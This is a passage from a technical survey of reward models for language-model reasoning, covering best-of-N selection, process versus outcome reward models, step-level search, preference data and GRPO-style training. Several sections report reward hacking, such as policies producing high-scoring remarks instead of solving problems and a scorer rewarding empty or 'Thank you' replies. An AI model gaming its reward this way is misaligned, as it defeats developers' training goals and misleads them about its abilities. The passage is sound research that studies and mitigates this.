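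Drawing more samples helps only if the selection method can pick out a correct one. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 32 samples include at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Majority voting still fails if the policy produces some wrong answer more often than the correct one, and more samples make that failure more certain. A reward model can pick out a rare correct solution, but only if it scores that solution above every wrong one.

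Liu and colleagues describe several hybrids of voting and best-of-N. One of them, Majority-of-the-Bests, draws many small sets from the samples, runs best-of-N on each and returns the answer that wins most often. Across the 15 possible pairs of solutions in the table, the answer 28 wins seven times, 22 five times and 38 three times, so the overrated solution, which gives 22, no longer decides the result. With sets of three, 22 beats 28 by ten sets to nine, so the method is sensitive to the size of the sets.

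### Turning step scores into one score

A process reward model gives several scores per solution, but best-of-N needs one. The usual choices are the minimum score, the product of the scores and the last score.

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.98, 0.97, 0.98, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.10, 0.15, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.80 |

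All three rules rank A first, but they order B and C differently. The product ranks B above C because C has two bad steps and B has one. The minimum and the last score rank C above B, and the last score barely penalizes C for its false products.

The Qwen team found that the minimum and the product suit models trained on correctness labels, while the last score suits models trained on completions. With a good correctness model, the choice between minimum and product makes little difference. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their 500 test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

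### Outcome against process models

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process reward models on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter policy. They trained the outcome model on 96 sampled solutions per problem, labelled by whether the final answer was correct. They initialised the process model with the outcome model's parameters, then trained it on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

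The comparison measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and, among solutions with a right answer, the share with at least one wrong step.

| Selection method | Wrong final answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Weighted voting, outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Weighted voting, process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The process model produced 20% fewer wrong steps than the outcome model and 5% fewer wrong answers. But people checked only 200 solutions per system, so the step-error rates of 4.4% for the outcome model and 3.5% for the process model correspond to about nine solutions and seven. The two annotators also disagreed a good deal. If only one had to find an error, the rates were 8.3% for the outcome model and 6.5% for the process model; if both had to, they were 0.6% and 0.5%. The experiment shows that either reward model is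 much better than voting, but not which of the two is better.

One reason for the similarity is that the outcome model had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train it. In grade-school problems a wrong step probably leads to a wrong answer most of the time, so checking the steps is a good way to predict the outcome.

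Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more human labels. A GPT-4-based policy generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Best-of-N solved 78.2% of the problems with the process model and, according to figures that Liu and colleagues collected, 72.4% with the outcome model. The outcome model did only slightly better than majority voting. The process model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

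The process model learned from PRM800K, whose solutions the researchers had chosen because they were convincing but wrong. The outcome model learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger that did not overlap with PRM800K. The researchers built the best model of each kind they could and did not match the training solutions, so the 5.8-point gap reflects differences in both the labels and the solutions.

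A smaller experiment removed this difference. Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on the same solutions with different labels. The process models learned from step labels produced by a large process model, while the outcome models learned from outcome labels produced by either that model or an answer key. When the small models were used to choose among 500 solutions, the process models did best at every training set size. This is the strongest evidence here for process labels, because only the labels differed between the small models.

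The small experiment may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between process and outcome supervision. In that experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and Uesato and colleagues had compared roughly those amounts.

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large models on recent exams that the policy could not have seen in training, choosing among 100 solutions to each question.

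| Examination | Questions | Outcome model | Process model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12, competition mathematics | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The outcome model did worse than voting on all three AP examinations, but its overall score was slightly higher because voting did badly on the competition problems. The process model was the best of the three on every examination.

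Liu and colleagues list nine comparisons between outcome and process models, and the process model does better in all of them. In six, both models choose among complete solutions, and the process model leads by an average of 3.3 points. In the other three, all from Setlur and colleagues, the outcome model chooses among complete solutions while the process model guides a beam search, and the average lead is 7.3 points. These three comparisons can't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the search.

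### Searching step by step

Best-of-N pays for every solution in full, including those that go wrong in the first line. Step-level beam search uses a process reward model to abandon such solutions early. With four candidates and a beam width of two, it would work like this on Ana's problem:

1. The policy writes four possible first steps. Two are "4 × 3 = 12", one is "4 × 3 = 14" and one is "4 + 3 = 7".
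2. The process model scores all four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The policy writes two different continuations of each, which makes four partial solutions again.
4. The program repeats the scoring and pruning until the solutions are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

Selecting among candidates at each step could greatly reduce the amount of text the policy must generate. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the policy gets each step right half the time. A complete solution is right one time in 16, so 16 independent solutions include a right one 64% of the time. A greedy search could generate the same amount of text by sampling 16 candidates for each step and keeping only the best. If the scorer always ranks right steps above wrong ones, this search almost never fails.

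If the scorer picks a right step only 90% of the time, a four-step search succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. Independent sampling with a perfect way of choosing the answer would do about as well. The search also can't undo an early wrong choice, because it discards the alternatives. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues chose after every step instead of at the end, and final-answer errors rose by one or two percentage points.

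The process model and the policy normally stay frozen during the search. According to *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026), this assumes that the scores remain reliable on questions the process model has never seen.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can return to a step that it passed over earlier. It stores the partial solutions as a tree, in which each branch is a possible next step, and repeats four operations. It follows the most promising branches down from the start, adds a new step at the end, estimates the value of the new partial solution, and updates the average value of every step on the path. A common rule for choosing a branch is

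priority = average value + c · √( log N / n )

Here n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to the point where it starts, and c controls how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. Suppose one possible first step has an average value of 0.7 after six visits and another has an average of 0.6 after two. With c = 0.5, their priorities are 0.99 and 1.11, so the search tries the less-visited step again. If the new partial solution gets a value of 0.9, that step's average rises to 0.7.

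In tree search, a reward model estimates the value of partial solutions, because there is no answer key at test time for checking completions. Cinquin and Pleiss found that a correctness model became less reliable deeper into a solution. This is a particular problem for tree search, because search can help most when the tree is deep.

Liu and colleagues recommend irreversible pruning when responses must be fast and backtracking for complex tasks where errors are costly. They also list uses outside mathematics, including translation, function calls and the actions of software agents. Some methods avoid having to define a step by searching over fixed-length blocks or single tokens.

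Comparisons of these methods usually count arithmetic operations or generated tokens, but *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) argues that the most compute-efficient method isn't necessarily the best for the whole system. For example, best-of-N can generate all its solutions in parallel, while beam search has to wait for scores after every step.

### Rewriting from the first flagged step

A process model can also help repair a finished solution. Liu and colleagues describe StepCo, in which a process model locates the error and the policy corrects it. With a threshold of 0.5, the scores for solution B flag only the last step. The policy keeps the first three lines and rewrites the subtraction, so it writes about a quarter as much as it would for a new solution.

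The first flagged step is a better place to restart than the lowest-scoring one. Suppose four steps score 0.95, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. The third may score lowest only because it builds on an error in the second, and restarting from the third would leave that error in place.

Rewriting the solutions that a scorer flags as wrong helps less when the policy is already good, because more of the flags are false alarms. Suppose the scorer flags 60% of wrong solutions and 10% of right ones, and rewriting fixes 40% of the flagged wrong solutions but spoils 20% of the flagged right ones. If 60% of the policy's solutions are right at first, rewriting fixes 9.6% of all solutions and spoils 1.2%. If 95% are right at first, it fixes 1.2% and spoils 1.9%, so accuracy falls.

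A process model can also determine which policy writes a step. In reward-guided speculative decoding, which Liu and colleagues class as a refinement method, a small model drafts each step and a larger one rewrites it if the process model rejects the draft. If the small model uses 1 unit of compute per step, the larger model uses 10, and 20% of the steps are replaced, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units per step plus the compute for scoring, compared with 10 for the larger model alone.

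Language models can try to correct themselves without a reward model, but Liu and colleagues cite studies in which even some state-of-the-art models struggled to do so, partly because they did not check their own work reliably.

### Dividing the budget by difficulty

Easy and hard problems may need different methods. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this on MATH with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a process reward model for search and separately trained the policy to revise its own answers.

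The researchers sorted the 500 test problems into five difficulty levels by how often the policy solved them in 2,048 attempts. For each level and compute budget, they found the best method on half the problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Easier problems tended to benefit from revising one answer several times, since the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder problems needed separate attempts or a search over different approaches.

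According to the abstract, choosing methods this way is more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. For revisions, it outperformed best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, but for search with the process model, it only came close with that much computation, and only at some budgets.

Neither figure includes the compute used to measure difficulty. Sorting problems by actual success also requires knowing the correct answers, so Snell and colleagues tested a version that sorts them by the average score from a learned verifier. This version still used 2,048 samples per problem, far more than most users would generate to answer the question. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with less compute.

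They also compared extra computation at test time with a model about 14 times larger. The size of the small model's allowance depends on how much use the models get. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. Suppose both models train on X tokens and the larger one, with M times as many parameters, writes Y tokens in service. For the same total computation, the small model can write k times as much text, where

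k = M + 3(M − 1) · X/Y

With M = 14, k is 404 if X is ten times Y, 53 if they are equal, and about 18 if Y is ten times X. A lightly used small model can therefore use far more computation on each question, and in this case it often did better than the large one. With heavier use, the small model still did better on easy questions but did worse on hard ones. Extra computation helped very little on the hardest questions, because choosing among attempts doesn't help if none of them is right.

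Snell and colleagues first trained their process model on PRM800K but found that the model was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspect that the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset were too different from PaLM 2's. They switched to labels from completions written by their own policy, which removed the mismatch and also provided value estimates for the search.

### Policies that already reason at length

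The policies in these experiments wrote fairly short solutions. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both from 2025, learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning in which they often check and correct themselves. An external scorer helps less if the policy has already found most of its own mistakes.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, sampled up to 64 solutions from these two models on three mathematics contests. They chose answers by majority vote, by best-of-N with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen process model, and by having each of the two models judge its own solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 64 samples. The last column shows what a perfect selector would achieve.

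| Policy | Contest | Majority vote | External process model | Policy's own judgement | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| QwQ-32B | CNMO 2024 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 93.3 |
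| DeepSeek-R1 | CNMO 2024 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.9 |

With 64 samples, the external process model did no better than voting on any contest. Across all four sample sizes, it beat voting in 2 of 24 comparisons, lost in 5 and tied in 17. The policies' own judgements beat the external model in 15 comparisons, tied in 9 and never lost.

The differences are small in absolute terms. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and self-judgement gained only four problems over voting in the whole table. Liu and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that self-evaluation beats external process models by at least 3.3 points. In Feng and colleagues' results, that margin is one AIME problem, and the nine ties contradict the claim that it is a minimum.

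The result may also reflect the policies' strength as judges rather than any advantage in judging their own solutions. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.7 and 83.5 when prompted as judges, compared with 78.3 for the external model. They also write out their judgements, while the external model is a scalar model that reads each solution once and uses much less computation. Separating these explanations would require having QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 judge each other's solutions.

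Feng and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest step score, which may have further disadvantaged the external model. One abandoned false start could give a long solution a low score even if later steps corrected it.

Models judged their own solutions poorly on the hardest problems. On one CNMO problem, 3 of QwQ-32B's 64 solutions were right (4.7%). It approved 55 of the 64, and only 2 of those were right (3.6%), which is worse than picking at random. DeepSeek-R1 also did no better than chance on this problem, since 19 of its 64 solutions were right (29.7%), compared with 10 of the 39 it approved (25.6%). Feng and colleagues consider it more reliable than QwQ-32B because a larger share of the solutions it approved were right.

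Across all the hard problems listed, the models' judgements were somewhat better than chance. Of the solutions DeepSeek-R1 approved, 18% were correct, compared with 12% of all its solutions. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 3.4% and 2.3%.

Feng and colleagues also tried giving each judge its own solution to the problem as a reference. This helped Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had not learned to reason at length. Its reported ProcessBench average rose from 45.1 to 63.9, but the four scores behind the second figure average 58.8. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with the reference, perhaps because their own wrong solutions misled them.

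This evidence comes from two policies, 78 problems and one external process model that predates both policies' wide use as judges. It gives little reason to use a scalar process model of that generation when majority voting is possible. Better selection could still help, though. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B found a right answer to 28 of the 30 problems in 64 attempts, but majority voting selected a right answer for only 23 of those, and the model's own judgement did so for 24.

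## Selecting data and training the policy

Developers can use a reward model to train a policy as well as to choose answers for users. They can filter the policy's responses by score and fine-tune it on those that remain, or they can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning while the policy keeps generating new responses.

### Filtering samples for fine-tuning

In rejection sampling, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, a scorer filters out the poor ones, and the policy trains on the rest with ordinary supervised learning. RAFT (2023) keeps the highest-reward response for each prompt. ReST (2023) keeps every response above a threshold and raises the threshold each round.

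ReST applies a shared threshold to responses from different prompts, but Bradley–Terry scores aren't reliably comparable across prompts. RAFT avoids this problem by comparing only responses to the same prompt.

In mathematics, developers often filter by the final answer alone, which keeps solution C. Suppose again that the policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The filter removes B, so C's share rises from 20% to 29% (0.2/0.7). A policy that imitates these data exactly will write "4 × 3 = 14" more often than before. Further rounds don't help, because everything the policy now writes passes the filter.

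Filtering also shifts the mix of problems towards those the policy can already solve. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions to each of 100,000 problems from a small mathematics model and kept one correct solution per problem. Only about 34,000 problems had one. A problem that a policy solves half the time has a 99.6% chance of passing this filter, but one that it solves 5% of the time has only a 34% chance.

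### Building preference pairs

Filtering discards bad responses, whereas DPO also uses them to teach the policy what to avoid. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), one language model writes several responses to a prompt and grades them out of five. The best and worst responses form a preference pair. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, then writes and grades new responses in the next round. Because the same model does both, any bias in its grading can carry over from one round to the next.

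Pairs labelled by final answers have the same weakness as filtered solutions. C ranks above B because only C's final answer matches the answer key, but C's first line has "4 × 3 = 14" where B's has "4 × 3 = 12". Training on this pair raises the probability of the wrong step relative to the correct one.

Step-DPO, also from 2024, compares single steps that follow the same correct text. For solution B, the shared text is the first three lines, the chosen step is "50 − 22 = 28" and the rejected step is "50 − 22 = 38". For C, the error is in the first step, so "4 × 3 = 12" is chosen over "4 × 3 = 14" with no shared steps before them. A person or a model has to find the first error in each solution, as in labelling data for a process reward model.

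This improves on ordinary pairs more when the two responses diverge early. A and B share their first three lines, whose probabilities cancel in the DPO loss, so a pair of complete solutions already isolates the subtraction. But most sampled solutions are worded differently from the first sentence onward, so an ordinary pair spreads the correction over all of the text.

The Step-DPO paper found that corrected steps sampled from the policy itself worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4. The paper attributed this to human and GPT-4 text being different from the policy's own.

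### When higher-scored data train a worse model

Qian and colleagues tested whether solutions with higher reward scores make better training data. They assembled four sets of solutions to their 34,000 problems: those written by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the small model to be trained; the same solutions after GPT-5.2 had repaired them; the solutions in the source dataset; and solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch. They scored each set with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, then trained the small model on each set and measured its average accuracy on five benchmarks.

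They also measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to the model that will learn from it. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| Training solutions | Mean reward score | Perplexity | Accuracy, dynamic fine-tuning | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.0 | 23.3 |
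| From the source dataset | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.3 | 16.7 |
| Small model's own, repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.1 | 19.6 |
| Small model's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.1 | 22.7 |

Under dynamic fine-tuning, accuracy fell steadily as the reward score rose. Results were similar for three other small models. Under ordinary fine-tuning, however, the set with the highest score did best, by half a point, so the paradox is less general than the paper's abstract suggests.

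The training method may account for part of the three-point lead that the model's own solutions have over the repaired ones. Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model already gives to that token, so a token with a probability of 0.1 keeps 10% of its weight. Text unlike the model's own therefore has less influence, which favours the model's own solutions. Two thirds of the lead also comes from a single benchmark, Minerva.

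A further experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers asked the stronger model for the same repairs but told it to keep the small model's style. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model made the repairs, the data scored only 1.37 and accuracy under dynamic fine-tuning rose to 39.1. When GPT-5.2 made them, the data scored 1.81 and accuracy was 38.2. Since the second set scored nearly as high as the solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch, a high score does no harm in itself, but it doesn't measure how easily a particular model can learn from a text.

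These comparisons are all between data sources, so they don't test whether a reward model can pick the better of two solutions from the same policy, which it must do in RAFT. Developers choosing between sources should run a small training trial instead of comparing mean scores.

### How the reward enters reinforcement learning

An outcome reward arrives once, after the last token. Process rewards arrive at the end of each step, and a step's credit is normally its return, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Suppose the four steps of solution B receive rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.5. Their returns are 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. The last step, which is wrong, has the lowest return, but the two correct steps before it also have negative returns because the sums include its −0.5.

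Process and outcome rewards can be added together in one return. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives each process reward to its own step and the outcome reward only to the last step. The outcome still affects every step because it is part of every step's return.

The algorithm also needs a standard for deciding whether a reward is good. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return. GRPO avoids this cost by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and comparing them with one another:

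advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the policy writes A, B, C and a fourth solution, D, which reaches 28 with sound reasoning and fewer words. The learned scores below are invented.

| Solution | Answer check | Advantage | Learned score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.58 | 2.0 | +0.63 |
| B | 0 | −1.73 | 0.5 | −1.26 |
| C | 1 | +0.58 | 1.0 | −0.63 |
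| D | 1 | +0.58 | 2.5 | +1.26 |

With the answer check, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A and C get the same positive advantage. The learned scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.79, which makes C's advantage negative.

With one reward per response, every token in the response gets the same advantage A. GRPO then adjusts each token's probability by maximising

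min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

minus the usual KL penalty. Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response, and clip keeps a number between two limits. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops improving once a token in A is 1.2 times as probable as before, or a token in B only 0.8 times as probable. This keeps one batch of scores from changing the policy too much.

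The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each response. Each token in a wrong 1,000-token response therefore receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong 100-token response, so training discourages long wrong responses less strongly than short ones.

GRPO subtracts the mean score of a prompt's responses, which removes any constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for that prompt. This makes GRPO well suited to Bradley–Terry models. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the differences between scores and can harm training. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as 0, 1, 0 and 1. If the 0.01 gap is noise, the policy trains on it as strongly as it would on a real gap of 1.

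*GOPO* (2026) discards even more of the information in the scores, keeping only their ranks. Its policy reached GRPO's final validation reward early, at step 175, and at that point won 52% of comparisons with the fully trained GRPO policy. In that test, using ranks made training faster but hardly improved the responses.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

*RRC*, from August 2026, turns a pairwise judge's verdicts into rewards by counting wins. If four responses are ranked D, A, C, B, they get rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which normalise to advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Any group of four with a clear ranking gets these same advantages, however close the responses are in quality.

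The paper's other version compares each response with a fixed set of anchors, responses that a reference policy generated beforehand. If all four responses beat every anchor, they get equal rewards, so training doesn't make any of them more or less likely. Anchors also provide a standard that doesn't change as the policy improves.

The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before answering, trained with reward models of the same size.

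| Source of the reward | Single judgement | Majority of eight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | – |
| Generative model, probability of the verdict | 35.8 | – |
| Generative model, wins against other samples | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| Generative model, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 41.3 |

The improvement from 35.8% to 41.3% thus includes the effect of voting. Without voting, anchors add 3.6 points. The scalar model was also at a disadvantage because it was trained only on preference labels, while the generative model was trained on both the labels and written human explanations.

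The paper presents anchors as a way to save computation, but they do so only when there are few of them. Comparing eight samples with one another takes 28 judgements, whereas comparing each with eight anchors takes 64. With eight votes per comparison, the anchors require 512 written judgements for one prompt, while a scalar model would need eight short forward passes.

### The case for process rewards in training

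Step scores help in choosing among finished solutions, and they can also serve as rewards in training. In 2023, Math-Shepherd used PPO to train a fine-tuned Mistral-7B with a reward after every step, and accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome reward improved the model by less. Setlur and colleagues reward each step's progress, which is the change it makes in the chance of success. They report that their method was five to six times as sample-efficient as outcome rewards in reinforcement learning.

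PRIME, from 2025, needs no step labels. It scores the policy's tokens with an implicit reward model and keeps training that model on the policy's latest responses, using only whether their answers are right. The reward model can therefore adapt when the policy's style changes.

The gain from this is hard to establish. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a PRIME model averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, while two models trained from the same base with answer checks alone averaged 48.0% and 48.3%. The models' training data differed, which could easily explain a lead of less than a point.

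### The case against them

In January 2025, the DeepSeek-R1 paper listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts because general reasoning has no clear division into steps, automatic step labels are unreliable, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. The paper added that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model to prevent this complicates training. It still described such models as useful for ranking finished answers.

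The paper gave no figures for these attempts, so its verdict rests on the judgment of experienced developers, not a controlled comparison. Other evidence supports it, though. Liu and colleagues find the advantage of process models less clear in online reinforcement learning than in selection and search. Outcome rewards can do better in online training, and process rewards can lead to severe reward hacking, perhaps because too few step labels leave their scores noisy.

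Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, question whether step labels are necessary even in principle. They consider a fixed dataset of attempts where only each attempt's total reward is known. A learner can estimate step rewards by choosing values whose sums best match these totals. Matching the totals does not by itself guarantee correct step rewards, since an error of +5 on one step and −5 on another would leave the total unchanged.

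Their proof relies on attempts that cross. Suppose many attempts pass through the same state by different routes and then continue in different ways. If the fitted rewards were badly wrong before that state, the errors could not cancel against every possible continuation, and some totals would come out wrong. With H steps per attempt and N attempts, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of the order

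H^1.5 · √( C · log(R/δ) / N )

where R is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C measures coverage. C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy reaches them and how often the dataset does. Learning from outcomes is then no harder than learning from steps, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

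Those factors can be large. N must grow with the cube of H to keep the bound constant, so going from 4 steps to 20 requires 125 times as many attempts. The theorem also assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards, the true reward function is among the candidates, and C is not too large.

Of the proof's assumptions, the one about C fails for text. For example, a task might have ten binary choices, a dataset in which each choice was made at random, and a new policy that always picks the first option. If the state records only how many choices have been made, each state-action pair is at most twice as common under the new policy as in the dataset, so C is 2. If the state records every choice so far, the final state identifies the whole attempt, and C is 2^10, or 1,024. A language model's state is all of the text written so far. Once two solutions differ, they never reach the same state,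 so the crossings that the proof relies on don't occur.

The theory doesn't settle the matter for language models. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing DPO, that for token-level language models their coverage measure essentially reduces to coverage of complete responses. C can then grow exponentially with response length, so the theorem guarantees little about either kind of feedback. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies learners that collect their own data, proves that outcome feedback can be exponentially worse than feedback at every step.

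In a second theorem, which is more useful here, Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by its progress leads to the same optimal policy as the original reward, whichever policy is used to measure progress, while rewarding steps by their value can lead to a worse one. To see why, suppose Solution A's chance of success is 0.80 at the start and 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00 after its four steps. The values add up to 3.83, and a pointless remark after the first step would add another 0.90. The same remark would add nothing to the total progress, which is 0.20.

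### The minimum in place of the sum

Correctness scores have the same problem with padding as values do. Suppose a process model gives 0.9 to a correct or harmless step and −0.9 to a wrong one.

| Response | Sum of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| A: four correct steps | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| B with four harmless remarks added: seven acceptable steps, one wrong | 5.4 | −0.9 |

When a response's value is the sum of its step scores, a wrong solution with enough padding outranks a right one. In training runs by Cheng and colleagues, policies learned to produce high-scoring remarks about how to approach a problem and stopped solving it. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest step score as the value of the response. Steps up to and including the worst one receive that score as their return, and later steps receive zero. In practice, the software multiplies each score r by a weight proportional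 to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1, so nearly all of the weight falls on the worst step.

This loses some of the detail in process rewards. In solution B the error comes last, so all four steps get the same penalty, as they would from an answer check. In solution C, an answer check rewards every line, but PURE penalises "4 × 3 = 14" if the process model recognises the error and scores it lowest.

The researchers trained their scorer on PRM800K and used about 8,000 MATH problems for reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks.

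| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer check on every problem | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, with an answer check on a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

With the sum, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy scored about 30, well below the base model. With the minimum, step scores alone reached the same accuracy as answer checks in about 30% as many training steps, but reward hacking began at step 270. The process model gave high scores to replies such as "Thank you" and to empty ones, because it detected no errors in them and couldn't predict that no solution would follow. The table reports the best checkpoint of each run, so it doesn't show this decline.

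Adding answer checks for 800 problems kept training stable. The combination leads by five points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a contest with 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead is 0.6 points. The leads on the other two base models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, depend much less on AMC23 and are better evidence that the combination helps.

PURE's process model scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen team's model of the same size. A better process model might delay reward hacking further, but the experiments don't test this.

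### Combining answer checks with judged quality

PURE applies its answer check to only some problems. DeepSeek-R1 also varies the reward by prompt, using rules for mathematics and code and learned reward models for general requests. Combining rule-based and learned rewards for the same response is harder.

A weighted sum of a correctness check and a judge's quality score can reward a wrong answer for being well written. If the check gives 0 or 1 and the judge gives up to 5, a wrong answer with a 5 beats a right answer with a 2 whenever the judge's weight is more than a third of the check's. Multiplying the two scores prevents this, since a wrong answer always gets 0.

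In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several combinations on Qwen2.5-7B. The score they call a process reward covers the whole solution rather than each step. A 20-billion-parameter judge model reads the solution alongside a reference solution and scores its reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. Training on this score alone brought accuracy on OlympiadBench to 44.0% by step 300. Responses then kept getting longer, the judge's average score rose to 1, and accuracy fell to 2.4%.

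An answer check avoids that collapse but provides less and less training signal, because more groups come to contain only right answers and therefore have zero advantages. The share of responses without signal rose from about 40% to 69% during training, and accuracy peaked at 46.3% before falling to 43.0%.

PAPO adds two advantages. The first normalises the answer check over the whole group. The second normalises the judge's marks over the correct answers only, and is zero for wrong ones. If the judge gives A and D full marks and C 0.5, the results are as follows.

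| Solution | Answer check | Judge's mark | Advantage from the product | Advantage under PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +0.90 | +1.28 |
| B | 0 | – | −1.51 | −1.73 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.84 |
| D | 1 | 1 | +0.90 | +1.28 |

PAPO discourages the lucky solution more strongly than the product does, but still ranks it above the wrong one. On OlympiadBench, PAPO reached 51.3%, compared with 46.7% for the product and 49.6% for normalising the judge's marks over all responses, including wrong ones. Across five base models and six benchmarks, PAPO beat training on answer checks alone in 28 of 30 comparisons.

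When all answers in a group are right, the check is 1 for every answer, so the product equals the judge's mark, and normalising it gives exactly PAPO's second advantage. This contradicts Tan and colleagues' claim that the product fails partly because it gives almost no signal in such groups. PAPO's improvement over the product must come from groups that mix right and wrong answers, where PAPO puts more distance between good and bad reasoning, as the table shows.

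The judge's marks do seem to matter. Replacing them with random marks made training worse than using the answer check alone. With marks based on length, accuracy briefly reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. The judge agreed with human annotators on 94.6% of solutions with right answers, although such agreement is easy to reach if most of those solutions deserve full marks. A 120-billion-parameter judge with a finer marking scale raised accuracy to 54.7%.

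In larger groups, adding two normalised advantages can teach the policy to avoid a right answer more than a wrong one. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are right, and the judge marks down the reasoning in one of the eight. That response gets +1 for its answer and −2.65 for its reasoning, a total of −1.65, while each wrong answer gets −1. This can't happen with the groups of eight used in the experiments. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), a different method also called PAPO, prevents it for any group size by combining the two advantages so that the secondary reward can never reverse the order set by the primary one.

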